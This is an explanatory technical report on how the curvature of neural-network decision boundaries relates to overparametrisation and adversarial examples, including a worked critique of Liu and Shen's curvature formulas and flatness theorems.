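# Curved decision boundaries in overparametrised neural networks and their connection to adversarial robustness

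## What are decision boundaries, curvature and adversarial examples?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the network labels a collection of example images correctly. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed in 2013 that well-chosen changes to an image's pixel values can make a well-trained network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

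One explanation for adversarial examples is the shape of the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the network's answer changes. This explanation rests on three claims: modern networks have far more parameters than they need to fit their training data, the extra parameters make the boundary highly curved, and a highly curved boundary passes close to ordinary inputs, so adversarial examples lie close to the data.

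Each of these links could fail independently of the others. A network might have more parameters than it needs and still form a gently curved boundary, and a flat boundary might still lie very close to the data. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) remark in a footnote to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, their review of the geometry of adversarial examples, that how easily someone can fool a classifier depends on the distance to the boundary, not on its shape.

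Curvature is still a popular explanation for adversarial examples, and *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that many theoretical models of them rely on high curvature or sharp corners. Other explanations compete with it, and some directly contradict it. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (2024) finds no consensus among explanations that include a nearly linear boundary, a highly curved one, a boundary too close to the data, and a reliance on patterns that predict the class well but are easy to disturb. An earlier review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reports that different researchers have attributed adversarial examples to boundaries that are too flat, too curved or too inflexible. Some of this disagreement is real, but some may be only verbal, because "curvature" refers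 to at least four different quantities in this literature.

### Scores, boundaries and margins

A network that sorts inputs into two classes computes a real number, the score $f(x)$, whose sign gives the class. For example, if inputs have two coordinates and $f(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$, the input $(3, 4)$ scores 20 and falls in the positive class, while the origin scores −5 and falls in the negative class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x) = 0$, which in this example is a straight line. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, it is normally a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions.

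A network with more than two classes computes a score $f_i$ for each class $i$ and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs where $f_i = f_j$ and no other score is higher. The difference $f_i - f_j$ then replaces $f$, so the two-class case is enough for most of what follows.

The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the shortest distance to any input that receives a different answer, and calls the average margin over the data distribution class stability. For a linear score, the margin is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient, the vector of first derivatives. The gradient in the example is $(3, 4)$, with length 5, so the margin of the input $(3, 4)$ is $20/5 = 4$. The shortest route from this input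 reaches the boundary at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and meets it at a right angle. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) points out that the shortest route also meets a smooth, curved boundary at a right angle. If it arrived at a slant, we could shorten it by sliding its end point along the boundary.

No such formula exists for a real network, so researchers have to search for the closest boundary point. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes and looked for the closest point at which its two scores tie. For one ship image, they found a tie at distance 0.178. A standard attack, which pushes the image towards the label "plane" while staying within a distance of 0.5, returned an adversarial image 0.494 away. That is almost three times as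 far, so using it as the margin would have been an overestimate. An attack yields only an upper bound on the margin, and so does Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's search, because their optimisation problem can have several local solutions.

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input, and it gives a lower bound on the margin. In the linear example, $L$ is 5. The function cannot change from $f(x)$ to zero over a distance shorter than $|f(x)|/L$, so the margin is at least that long. This bound is exact for a linear score but can be very loose for a network, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space.

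Another defect of the Lipschitz constant is that it depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying the example score by 10 raises the constant from 5 to 50, but every answer and the boundary stay the same, and the margin of $(3, 4)$ is still 4. Von Berg and colleagues give this as their reason for working with distances in the input space instead.

### Width, depth and spare parameters

The networks in question compute their score in layers. Liu and Shen (2020), in *Some Geometrical and Topological Properties of DNNs’ Decision Boundaries*, whose curvature formulas come up in the next section, write a network with one hidden layer as

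$$f(x) = a^{\top}\sigma(Wx + b) + c.$$

Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs using one row of the matrix $W$, adds the corresponding entry of $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, called the activation. The vector $a$ and the number $c$ combine the units' outputs into a score. The width is the number of units in a layer, and the depth is the number of layers. With two inputs and three hidden units, $W$ has 6 parameters, $b$ and $a$ have 3 each, and $c$ is one more, for a total of 13. A second hidden layer of three units adds 12 more. Widening and deepening both add parameters, but they may affect the boundary differently.

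A network is overparametrised when it has more trainable parameters than it needs to fit every training example. In *Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues use the rougher definition "more parameters than training data" and list ResNet-152, an image classifier, at 60.3 million parameters. ImageNet, the usual training set for such a network, has about 1.3 million images, so ResNet-152 has more than forty parameters per image.

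The interpolation threshold is the smallest model size at which a perfect fit is possible. For a polynomial fitted to 10 points with different horizontal positions, the threshold is 10 coefficients, because a polynomial with 10 can pass through all the points and one with 9 generally cannot. A classifier can need far fewer parameters, because its score only has to have the right sign for each example. If a straight line separates the two classes, a linear score with three parameters can fit a million examples perfectly. Whether a model can fit perfectly therefore depends on the data as well as on its parameter count.

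The interpolation threshold matters because behaviour on new data can change there. Von Berg and colleagues describe double descent, in which the error on unseen data first rises near the threshold as models grow and then falls again. Comparing a network at the threshold with one far beyond it may therefore give a different result from comparing two networks that are both far beyond it, even though both comparisons involve adding parameters.

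### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The Euclidean norm, written $\ell_2$, is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The maximum norm, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The Euclidean and maximum norms can give very different sizes for the same perturbation. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.5 could change one of these numbers by 0.5, turning a single dark spot bright, or change all 3,072 by about 0.009, which nobody would see. In the maximum norm, the first change is more than fifty times as large as the second. Distances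 in this report are Euclidean unless the text gives another norm, and curvature in the ordinary sense is also based on Euclidean distance.

Adversarial perturbations differ from random noise in that someone chooses their direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues stress that most networks withstand a great deal of random noise but fail under tiny adversarial perturbations. High dimension explains much of this difference, even when the boundary is flat. In $d$ dimensions, a random step moves only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in any given direction. If the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier were flat and 0.2 away, a step of 0.2 straight towards it would reach it, while a random step would need a length of roughly 11.

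Adversarial training is the best-known defence. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct labels. Adversarial training first perturbs each training input, within a set radius $\epsilon$, so as to raise the loss as much as possible, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed input. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the parameters and $y$ for the correct label, it seeks

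$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\max_{\lVert r\rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + r, y; \theta)\Big).$$

In the linear example, with $\epsilon = 1$ and Euclidean length, the worst perturbation moves $(3, 4)$ to $(2.4, 3.2)$ and lowers its score from 20 to 15. The procedure would train on the perturbed point. In a deep network the inner maximum has no closed form, so training has to run an attack at every step. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that this takes up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

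*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, one of them adversarially trained with a perturbation size of 0.5. The results show both the vulnerability to adversarial examples and that adversarial training reduces it.

| Length of perturbation | Accuracy after standard training | Accuracy after adversarial training |
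|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 86.29% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 79.93% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |

The defence costs a few points of accuracy on clean images and still leaves about a third of the answers wrong at length 0.5.

### Curvature, from a circle to a boundary

A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, measured in units of one over length. A small circle bends sharply and has high curvature, a huge one looks almost straight, and a straight line has curvature zero. For any other smooth curve, the circle that fits best at a given point is called the osculating circle. It matches the curve's position, direction and rate of turning there. The curve's curvature at that point is one over the circle's radius, as Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explain in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*.

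A surface can bend differently in different directions. At any point on the surface, a plane that contains the normal (the line perpendicular to the surface) and a direction along the surface cuts it in a curve. The curvature of this curve measures how much the surface bends in that direction, and it can change as the plane turns about the normal. Its largest and smallest values occur in directions at right angles to each other and are called the principal curvatures. A surface in three-dimensional space has two principal curvatures at each point, and the decision boundary of a classifier with $d$ input coordinates has $d - 1$.

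Two common summaries of the principal curvatures are their average, called the mean curvature, and their product, called the Gaussian curvature. A sphere of radius $R$ in three dimensions has both principal curvatures equal to $1/R$, so its mean curvature is $1/R$ and its Gaussian curvature is $1/R^2$. A cylinder of radius $R$ has principal curvatures $1/R$ around its circumference and 0 along its axis, so its mean curvature is $1/(2R)$ and its Gaussian curvature is zero, even though its surface is curved.

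The product and the average of the principal curvatures both become misleading in high dimensions. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. If any of them is zero, the product is zero, however strongly the boundary bends in other directions. One sharply curved direction among 3,070 flat ones barely affects the average, but an attacker may use that direction.

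To compute principal curvatures from a score function, two ingredients are necessary. One is the gradient $\nabla f$, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The other is the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, which records how the gradient changes from place to place. Imagine a point moving along the boundary at unit speed, with velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$. Its score is zero all the way, so the first and second derivatives of the score along the path are zero as well:

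$$\nabla f \cdot v = 0, \qquad v^{\top} H v + \nabla f \cdot a = 0.$$

The first equation confirms that $v$ lies along the boundary. The second gives the part of the acceleration that points along the gradient, and at unit speed this is exactly the curvature of the slice:

$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^{\top} H v}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert}.$$

To get all the directions at once, let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length one and let $P = I - nn^{\top}$, the matrix that removes from any vector its component along $n$. This projects onto the tangent space, the flat space that touches the boundary at the point. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues, for directions in the tangent space, of

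$$-\frac{P H P}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert}.$$

For example, a sphere of radius $R = 2$ in three dimensions is the decision boundary of the score $f(x) = 4 - \lVert x \rVert^2$, which is positive inside. At the boundary point $(2, 0, 0)$, the gradient is $(-4, 0, 0)$, with length 4, and the Hessian is $-2$ times the identity matrix. Projecting the Hessian onto the tangent plane removes the first coordinate and leaves $-2$ in each of the other two. Dividing by 4 and changing the sign gives two principal curvatures of $1/2$, which match the expected value of $1/R$.

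The projected matrix also has a zero eigenvalue along the normal, which comes from the projection and is not a curvature of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues tested the formula, which they take from Poole and colleagues, on spheres of several sizes and concluded that it gives incorrect curvatures. But every error in their table equals $1/(nr)$, where $n$ is the dimension and $r$ the radius. This is exactly the error from averaging $n$ eigenvalues when $n - 1$ have the correct value $1/r$ and the one along the normal is zero. Without this zero, the formula agrees with their own method.

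### Which way is positive?

The sign of a surface's curvature depends on which side it is viewed from. A sphere's surface bends around an observer at its centre but away from an observer outside it.

This report treats curvature as positive when the boundary bends around the data point, like a sphere centred on it, and negative when the boundary bends away. The formula above follows this convention if $f$ is positive at the data point, because the gradient at the boundary then points towards the data point's side. For a data point outside the sphere, the sign of $f$ has to be flipped, which gives a curvature of $-1/2$. Where the boundary has positive curvature in every direction, the class region is locally convex, which it is not where the curvature is negative.

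Most of the sources agree on the sign of curvature, though their wording differs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues draw positive curvature as a boundary that lies inside a disk of radius $1/\kappa$ on the data point's side, so that a sideways step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat one. Their formula has no minus sign because their gradient points away from the data point. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) has the same picture, with an arc of positive curvature that encloses the boundary as seen from the source image. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* equates negative curvature with highly non-convex class regions, which is consistent with the same sign convention.

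Paiton and colleagues also use positive curvature to mean that the boundary bends around the data point, although their phrase "bowing inward towards" the point could easily be read as a bulge towards it. Their formula carries the minus sign and uses the correct class's score minus the other's, which makes curvature positive when the boundary bends around the point. They also note that at the boundary point closest to an input, curvature can be positive only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. This holds for a boundary that wraps around the input, since a tighter one would come closer somewhere else, but the condition would make no sense for a bulge.

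The meaning of the main measurements depends on the sign convention. For example, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports that boundaries near natural images are biased towards negative curvature, which means they tend to bend away from the images. Liu and Shen's formula for two-dimensional inputs takes an absolute value, so it gives curvature without a sign. Poole and colleagues tie the sign to the direction of the gradient, which reverses if one swaps the two classes.

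### Four things called curvature

So far, "curvature" has meant the curvature of the decision boundary. The word is also used for three other quantities, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The curvature of the score function is the Hessian $H$ itself, without projection or division by the gradient's length. It can be large even where the boundary is flat. For example, the score $e^{x_1} - 1$ bends upwards everywhere, but its boundary is the flat surface $x_1 = 0$.

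Loss curvature is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to the input. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues build much of their review on it, because the loss is easy to compute around any data point, with no need to find the boundary first. It mixes the Hessian of the score with the square of its gradient. Take the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-f})$ for an input of the positive class. At the boundary the second-derivative matrix of this loss is

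$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\nabla f\, \nabla f^{\top} - \tfrac{1}{2}\, H.$$

The linear score $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ has a Hessian of zero and its boundary is a straight line, but the loss has curvature $25/4 = 6.25$ in the direction of the gradient.

The last quantity is the curvature of the loss in parameter space, where the network's parameters vary and the inputs stay fixed. Research on "flat minima", which von Berg and colleagues mention as a neighbouring line of work, is about this curvature. It can change even when the function the network computes stays the same. Suppose a hidden unit computes $\max(0, wx)$ and the output layer multiplies the result by $a$. Replacing $w$ by $10w$ and $a$ by $a/10$ doesn't change the scores, the boundary or the loss at any input, but it makes the second derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ a hundred times larger.

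Multiplying the score by 10 is a quick way to distinguish the first three. The table shows the results for the sphere of radius 2, at the point $(2, 0, 0)$, with the logistic loss.

| Quantity | With $f$ | With $10f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the boundary | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second derivative of the score, in any direction | −2 | −20 |
| Loss curvature, along the boundary | 1 | 10 |
| Loss curvature, across the boundary | 5 | 410 |

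The boundary's own curvature is unchanged because the factor of 10 appears in both the Hessian and the gradient's length and cancels. It doesn't cancel in any other quantity in the table. This makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes, whose scores may well differ in scale. A larger network could show a higher loss curvature simply because its scores are larger. Some published measurements of boundary curvature have the same problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the gradient's length in their theorem but not in the average curvature they measure. This doesn't affect the sign of their result, but its size can't be compared from one network to another.

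### Flat pieces and folds

Everything above assumes that the score has second derivatives. Many networks violate this assumption because they use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0, t)$, an activation that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its graph is two straight lines that meet in a kink at $t = 0$, where the derivative does not exist.

In a network of such units, each unit is either off or on, and as long as no unit switches, the score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) show in *The Geometry of Deep Networks* that the network divides the input space into convex cells with flat sides and applies one such linear rule in each cell. The decision boundary is therefore flat within a cell and bends only where it passes from one cell into the next.

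Four ReLU units can compute the score $f(x) = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$, since $|t| = \max(0, t) + \max(0, -t)$. Its decision boundary is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin. The Hessian is zero wherever it exists, so the curvature formula gives zero along the four sides. The formula is undefined at the corners, because the gradient jumps there. A path once around the diamond still turns through 360 degrees, as on a circle, but all of the turning happens at the corners, 90 degrees at each.

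The natural measure for such a boundary is the angle of the fold, the angle between the gradients on its two sides. Balestriero and colleagues use such angles to characterise how the boundary bends. The lengths of the gradients do not determine these angles, since two long gradients that point the same way make no fold.

A boundary with more pieces does not necessarily bend more sharply. Replacing the diamond's two axes with 50 evenly spaced directions takes 100 hidden units and makes the boundary a nearly circular polygon with 100 sides. This polygon has twenty-five times as many corners as the diamond, but its boundary is gentler because it turns only 3.6 degrees at each corner.

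To measure curvature in the ordinary sense, researchers have to smooth the folds or measure across them. Liu and Shen assume twice-differentiable activations, such as softplus, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha t})$, which approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Paiton and colleagues trained their networks with the exponential linear unit, which replaces ReLU's kink with a smooth bend. They call it twice differentiable, but in its standard form its second derivative jumps at zero. According to Paiton and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used finite differences, which compare the gradients at two points a short step apart. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues defend the general idea by arguing that a ReLU network looks smooth at a scale slightly coarser than its cells.

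The measured curvature then depends on the choice of scale. If one corner of the diamond is rounded off so that the 90-degree turn takes up a length of 0.1, the average curvature over that stretch is about 16. If the turn takes up only 0.01, the average is about 157, although the boundary has hardly moved. Raising $\alpha$ in softplus also increases the measured curvature, as does shortening the step in a finite difference that straddles the fold. Two curvature figures for ReLU networks are comparable only if they were computed with the same smoothing or the same step length.

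## What did Liu and Shen prove about the curvature of decision boundaries?

Liu and Shen derive formulas that express the curvature of a decision boundary in terms of a network's parameters. If extra parameters make the boundary more curved, such formulas should show how. Earlier researchers had computed curvature numerically, but Liu and Shen found no earlier work that systematically expressed it in terms of a network's weights. They published the paper in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2022 (volume 908, pages 64–75). The theorem numbers below follow the manuscript they revised in April 2021.

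Liu and Shen give the formulas, some conditions on the weights that make a boundary flat or partly straight, and a method for computing one topological property of a boundary. They make no claim about overparametrised networks and do not compare small networks with large ones, but their formulas help with that comparison because they show what the curvature depends on.

### Differentiating an equation that nobody can solve

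Liu and Shen study fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. The networks sort inputs into two classes and can have any number of hidden layers. The activation $\sigma$ must be twice differentiable and strictly increasing, like tanh, softplus or the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-t})$. ReLU meets neither condition. Liu and Shen also assume that the boundary is a smooth surface.

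With two inputs, $x$ and $y$, the boundary is the curve $f(x, y) = 0$. There is usually no way to solve this equation for $y$, but its derivatives are enough. Suppose that near some point the boundary is the graph of an unknown function $y(x)$. The score is zero all along the graph, so differentiating $f(x, y(x)) = 0$ gives $f_x + f_y\, y' = 0$, where subscripts denote partial derivatives. The slope of the boundary is therefore $y' = -f_x/f_y$. Differentiating again gives

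$$y'' = -\frac{f_{xx}f_y^2 - 2f_xf_yf_{xy} + f_x^2f_{yy}}{f_y^3}.$$

The textbook formula for the curvature of a graph is $|y''|\,(1 + y'^2)^{-3/2}$. Inserting the two derivatives and cancelling $f_y$ leaves

$$k = \frac{\left|f_{xx}f_y^2 - 2f_xf_yf_{xy} + f_x^2f_{yy}\right|}{(f_x^2 + f_y^2)^{3/2}}.$$

Liu and Shen stop one step earlier, with a version that divides by $f_y$ and is therefore undefined where the boundary is vertical. The version above works wherever the gradient is nonzero. It is the absolute value of the general formula in the previous section, applied to the single direction along the curve.

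Up to this point $f$ could be any smooth function. The network comes in through its derivatives. For one hidden layer, $f = \sum_i a_i\,\sigma(W_{i1}x + W_{i2}y + b_i) + c$, and

$$f_x = \sum_i a_i\sigma_i' W_{i1}, \qquad f_y = \sum_i a_i\sigma_i' W_{i2},$$

$$f_{xx} = \sum_i a_i\sigma_i'' W_{i1}^2, \qquad f_{xy} = \sum_i a_i\sigma_i'' W_{i1}W_{i2}, \qquad f_{yy} = \sum_i a_i\sigma_i'' W_{i2}^2.$$

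Here $\sigma_i'$ and $\sigma_i''$ are the derivatives of the activation at the weighted sum that unit $i$ receives. Liu and Shen expand the numerator of $k$ into a triple sum over units. Collecting its terms differently gives a form that is easier to read:

$$k = \frac{\left|\sum_i a_i\sigma_i''\,(W_{i1}f_y - W_{i2}f_x)^2\right|}{(f_x^2 + f_y^2)^{3/2}}.$$

The bracket is zero for a unit whose weight vector $(W_{i1}, W_{i2})$ points along the gradient, perpendicular to the boundary. Such a unit makes the score steeper or shallower there without bending the boundary. A unit whose weight vector points in another direction can bend it, and the terms of two units can cancel if they have opposite signs. The number of units affects the curvature only by setting how many terms are in the sum.

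For deeper networks, Liu and Shen write out the first derivatives, which are products of each layer's weights and activation slopes. They omit the second derivatives as too tedious. One could compute the curvature from the general formula, but they give no explicit expression for it in terms of the weights.

### A network with nine parameters

Take two tanh units, one for each input:

$$f(x, y) = \tanh x + \tanh y - 1.$$

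Both output weights are 1, $W$ is the identity matrix, both hidden biases are zero and $c = -1$, which makes nine parameters in total. The boundary crosses the diagonal $x = y$ where $\tanh x = 1/2$, at about $(0.549, 0.549)$. The first derivative of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2$, which is $0.75$ there, and the second is $-2\tanh(1 - \tanh^2)$, which is $-0.75$. So $f_x = f_y = 0.75$, $f_{xx} = f_{yy} = -0.75$ and $f_{xy} = 0$, and

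$$k = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.75^2}{(2 \times 0.75^2)^{3/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71.$$

The best-fitting circle at this point has a radius of about 1.4. The curve straightens as it approaches the axes, and its curvature at $x = 2$ is only about 0.14.

The boundary wraps around the positive class, which lies up and to the right. The signed curvature at the diagonal is therefore $+0.71$ for an input in the positive class and $-0.71$ for one in the negative class, whereas Liu and Shen's formula gives $0.71$ for both.

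### When is the boundary a straight line?

Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions for networks with two inputs and one hidden layer. Either one is supposed to guarantee a straight boundary:

- (a) $a_iW_{i1} = 0$ or $a_iW_{i2} = 0$, for all $i$;
- (b) $a_ia_j(W_{i1}W_{j2} - W_{i2}W_{j1}) = 0$, for all $i$ and $j$.

Condition (a) is ambiguous, but it has to mean that either no unit with a nonzero output weight depends on $x$, or none depends on $y$. Liu and Shen's proof works on this reading. It removes $x$ from every unit at once, which leaves an equation in $y$ alone, and each solution is a horizontal line. The condition could also be read as requiring only that each unit be independent of one input, which may differ between units. The nine-parameter network meets this weaker condition, since its first unit doesn't depend on $y$ and its second doesn't depend on $x$, but its boundary is curved.

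Condition (a), read correctly, is a special case of (b). The expression $W_{i1}W_{j2} - W_{i2}W_{j1}$ is zero exactly when the weight vectors of units $i$ and $j$ are parallel or one of them is zero. Condition (b) therefore requires all the units that contribute to the score to have parallel weight vectors. Under (a), none of these units uses $x$, so their weight vectors all lie along the $y$-axis and are parallel.

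Liu and Shen explain the result geometrically, using a space with one axis for each hidden unit. The matrix $W$ normally maps the input plane to a plane in this space, and the activation bends that plane into a curved surface. The output layer defines a flat sheet, the set of points $h$ where $a^{\top}h + c = 0$. This sheet cuts the surface along a curve, and the decision boundary consists of the inputs that land on that curve. When the rows of $W$ are all parallel, $W$ is rank-deficient, meaning that it maps some direction of the input space to zero. It then maps the input plane to a line, which the activation bends into a curve. The sheet normally meets this curve at isolated points, and the inputs that land on any one of these points form a straight line.

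A network that meets condition (b) can have more than one such line, all parallel. For example, the score $\tanh(x + 2) - \tanh(x - 2) - 1$ has parallel weight vectors, and its boundary consists of two vertical lines, very close to $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, with the positive class between them. The network's output still depends on only one weighted sum of its inputs.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the nine-parameter network has $c = 0$ instead of $c = -1$, its boundary is $\tanh x + \tanh y = 0$, which is the line $y = -x$ because tanh is an odd function. The weight vectors are still at right angles, so condition (b) fails, but the two units' contributions to the curvature cancel at every point of the boundary. Liu and Shen overlook this possibility in one step of the proof, where they write that zero curvature "requires" each product of weights in their triple sum to vanish,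 when only the sum has to. The theorem still holds, since it claims only that the conditions are sufficient.

Training is very unlikely to produce exactly parallel weight vectors, and random initial weights have probability zero of being parallel. The theorem would apply to more networks if it covered approximate cases, such as nearly parallel weight vectors. The rewritten formula suggests that the boundary is nearly flat in this case wherever the gradient is not also small, because the bracketed terms are small and the formula squares them. Liu and Shen do not state such a result, and they give no bound on the curvature of any network.

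### Surfaces that bend in only one direction

With three inputs the boundary is a surface, and Liu and Shen compute its Gaussian curvature, the product of its two principal curvatures. They treat the surface as a graph $z(x, y)$ and differentiate $f(x, y, z(x, y)) = 0$ as before. The result is

$$K = \frac{AB - C^2}{f_z^2\,(f_x^2 + f_y^2 + f_z^2)^2},$$

with

$$A = 2f_xf_zf_{xz} - f_{xx}f_z^2 - f_{zz}f_x^2,$$

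$$B = 2f_yf_zf_{yz} - f_{yy}f_z^2 - f_{zz}f_y^2,$$

$$C = f_xf_zf_{yz} + f_yf_zf_{xz} - f_xf_yf_{zz} - f_{xy}f_z^2.$$

We can check the formula on the sphere of radius 2 from the previous section, where $f = 4 - x^2 - y^2 - z^2$. At the top, $(0, 0, 2)$, the gradient is $(0, 0, -4)$, so $A = B = 32$ and $C = 0$. The formula gives $K = 1024/4096 = 1/4$, which matches the expected $1/R^2$. On the equator, $f_z$ is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so we have to swap the roles of $z$ and either $x$ or $y$ there.

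Theorem 4.2 gives two conditions under which $K$ is zero everywhere. The first, which also appears in Theorem 4.1, is that all the contributing units ignore the same input. The second is that their weight vectors become parallel once the first coordinate is deleted. Either condition leaves the score unchanged along some fixed direction, so the boundary is straight in that direction. Liu and Shen call the resulting surface developable, meaning it can be unrolled flat without stretching, like the side of a cylinder.

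Liu and Shen point out that a surface with zero Gaussian curvature need not be flat. If the nine-parameter network is given a third input $z$ that has no effect on its output, its boundary is the curve $\tanh x + \tanh y = 1$ extended along the $z$-axis. Where $x = y$, the principal curvatures of this surface are 0.71 and 0, so its Gaussian curvature is zero.

Theorem 4.2 is also narrower than the geometric argument behind it. If $Wv = 0$ for some nonzero vector $v$, then moving an input along $v$ changes no hidden unit, so the score stays the same and the boundary is straight along $v$. This holds for any such $v$ and any number of inputs. The theorem's conditions, however, cover only vectors along the first axis or in the plane of the other two. For other directions, Liu and Shen suggest rotating the input space first.

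For more than three inputs, Liu and Shen outline how to compute the Riemann curvature tensor, the standard description of curvature in higher dimensions. Like Gaussian curvature, this tensor is intrinsic, meaning it depends only on distances measured within the surface. It is zero wherever only one principal curvature is nonzero. A CIFAR-10 boundary that bends in one direction and is flat in the other 3,070 would therefore have zero Riemann curvature, however sharply it bends. Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the principal curvatures instead.

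### Deep networks and the word "dependent"

Theorem 4.3 extends the flatness conditions to any number of inputs and layers. It has two requirements. The first concerns some unit $n$ in the first hidden layer. Every path from this unit to the output must contain a zero weight, or in symbols

$$a_i\,W^L_{ij}\,W^{L-1}_{jk}\cdots W^2_{mn} = 0$$

for every choice of the units $i, j, k, \ldots, m$ along the way. Unit $n$ then has no influence on the score, and its weights can be anything. The second requirement is that the weight vectors of the remaining first-layer units are "linear dependent". The theorem concludes that the boundary is flat.

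In ordinary usage, vectors are linearly dependent when at least one of them is a weighted sum of the others. With this meaning the theorem is false. For example, take

$$f(x, y) = \tanh x + \tanh y + \tanh(x + y) - 1$$

and add a fourth unit with an output weight of zero to meet the first requirement. The other three weight vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the last is the sum of the first two. The boundary is still curved, with $k \approx 0.20$ where it crosses the diagonal.

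The ordinary meaning would be especially misleading for wide networks. Any set of more than $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions is linearly dependent, so every network whose first layer has at least two more units than there are inputs would automatically meet the second requirement. Switching off one unit would then flatten the boundary of any such network, which is absurd.

Liu and Shen must have meant "pairwise parallel" where they wrote "linear dependent". In the proof of Theorem 4.3, they conclude that the boundary is perpendicular to the weight vector of any remaining unit whose weights are not all zero. One flat boundary can be perpendicular to all of these vectors only if they are parallel to each other. They use the phrase in the same way in the proof of Theorem 4.1, where they go directly from "linear dependent" to the statement that every weight vector is a multiple of the first. With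 this change in wording, Theorem 4.3 is correct, since the whole network then depends on the input through a single weighted sum.

A second part of Theorem 4.3 does not require parallel vectors. It requires only that the remaining first-layer units do not depend on some input $x_q$. The boundary is then straight along the $x_q$ axis and may bend in other directions.

These conditions apply to the first layer because its weights act on the input before any activation function does. Making a later layer rank-deficient does not generally produce a flat boundary. In an earlier version of the work, *Geometry and Topology of Deep Neural Networks' Decision Boundaries*, Liu (2020) claimed that a network can form a closed boundary, one that completely encloses a region, only if its last hidden layer has more units than there are inputs. This is true for networks with one hidden layer but false for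 deeper ones. Feeding the score $f(x)$ of a network with a closed boundary into one further tanh unit gives a new score, $\tanh(f(x))$, that is zero at exactly the same inputs. The boundary is therefore still closed, but the last hidden layer has only one unit. The 2021 manuscript omits the claim.

### Why the total curvature cannot reveal wrinkles

The rest of Liu and Shen's paper uses curvature to find the topology of a boundary, meaning the properties that survive any amount of stretching and bending without tearing. For a single closed surface in three dimensions, the Euler characteristic $\chi$ is 2 minus twice the number of holes. It is 2 for a sphere, 0 for a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and −2 for a doughnut with two holes. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem relates it to the Gaussian curvature added up over the whole surface $S$:

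$$\iint_S K\,d\sigma = 2\pi\chi,$$

where $d\sigma$ is an element of area. A sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R^2$ and area $4\pi R^2$, so its total is $4\pi$ whatever its size. Liu and Shen's Theorem 5.1 applies this result to decision boundaries, and they describe it as a direct consequence of the classical theorem.

They tested the calculation on artificial data. They drew 600 random points on a sphere of radius 1 for one class, then doubled each point's distance from the centre to get the other class, on a sphere of radius 2. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 40 tanh units to separate the classes. After 500,000 steps of gradient descent, its training accuracy was 98.9%.

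To find the boundary, Liu and Shen computed the score on a three-dimensional grid with a spacing of 0.02 and used a standard Matlab routine to approximate the surface $f = 0$ with small triangles. They multiplied the area of each triangle by the Gaussian curvature from their formula and added up the results. The total was 12.65. The Gauss–Bonnet theorem gives $4\pi \approx 12.57$ for a surface shaped like a sphere, which is within 1% of their total, and zero for a torus. Since the theorem is already proved, the result is best understood as a successful check on the curvature formula and the numerical method.

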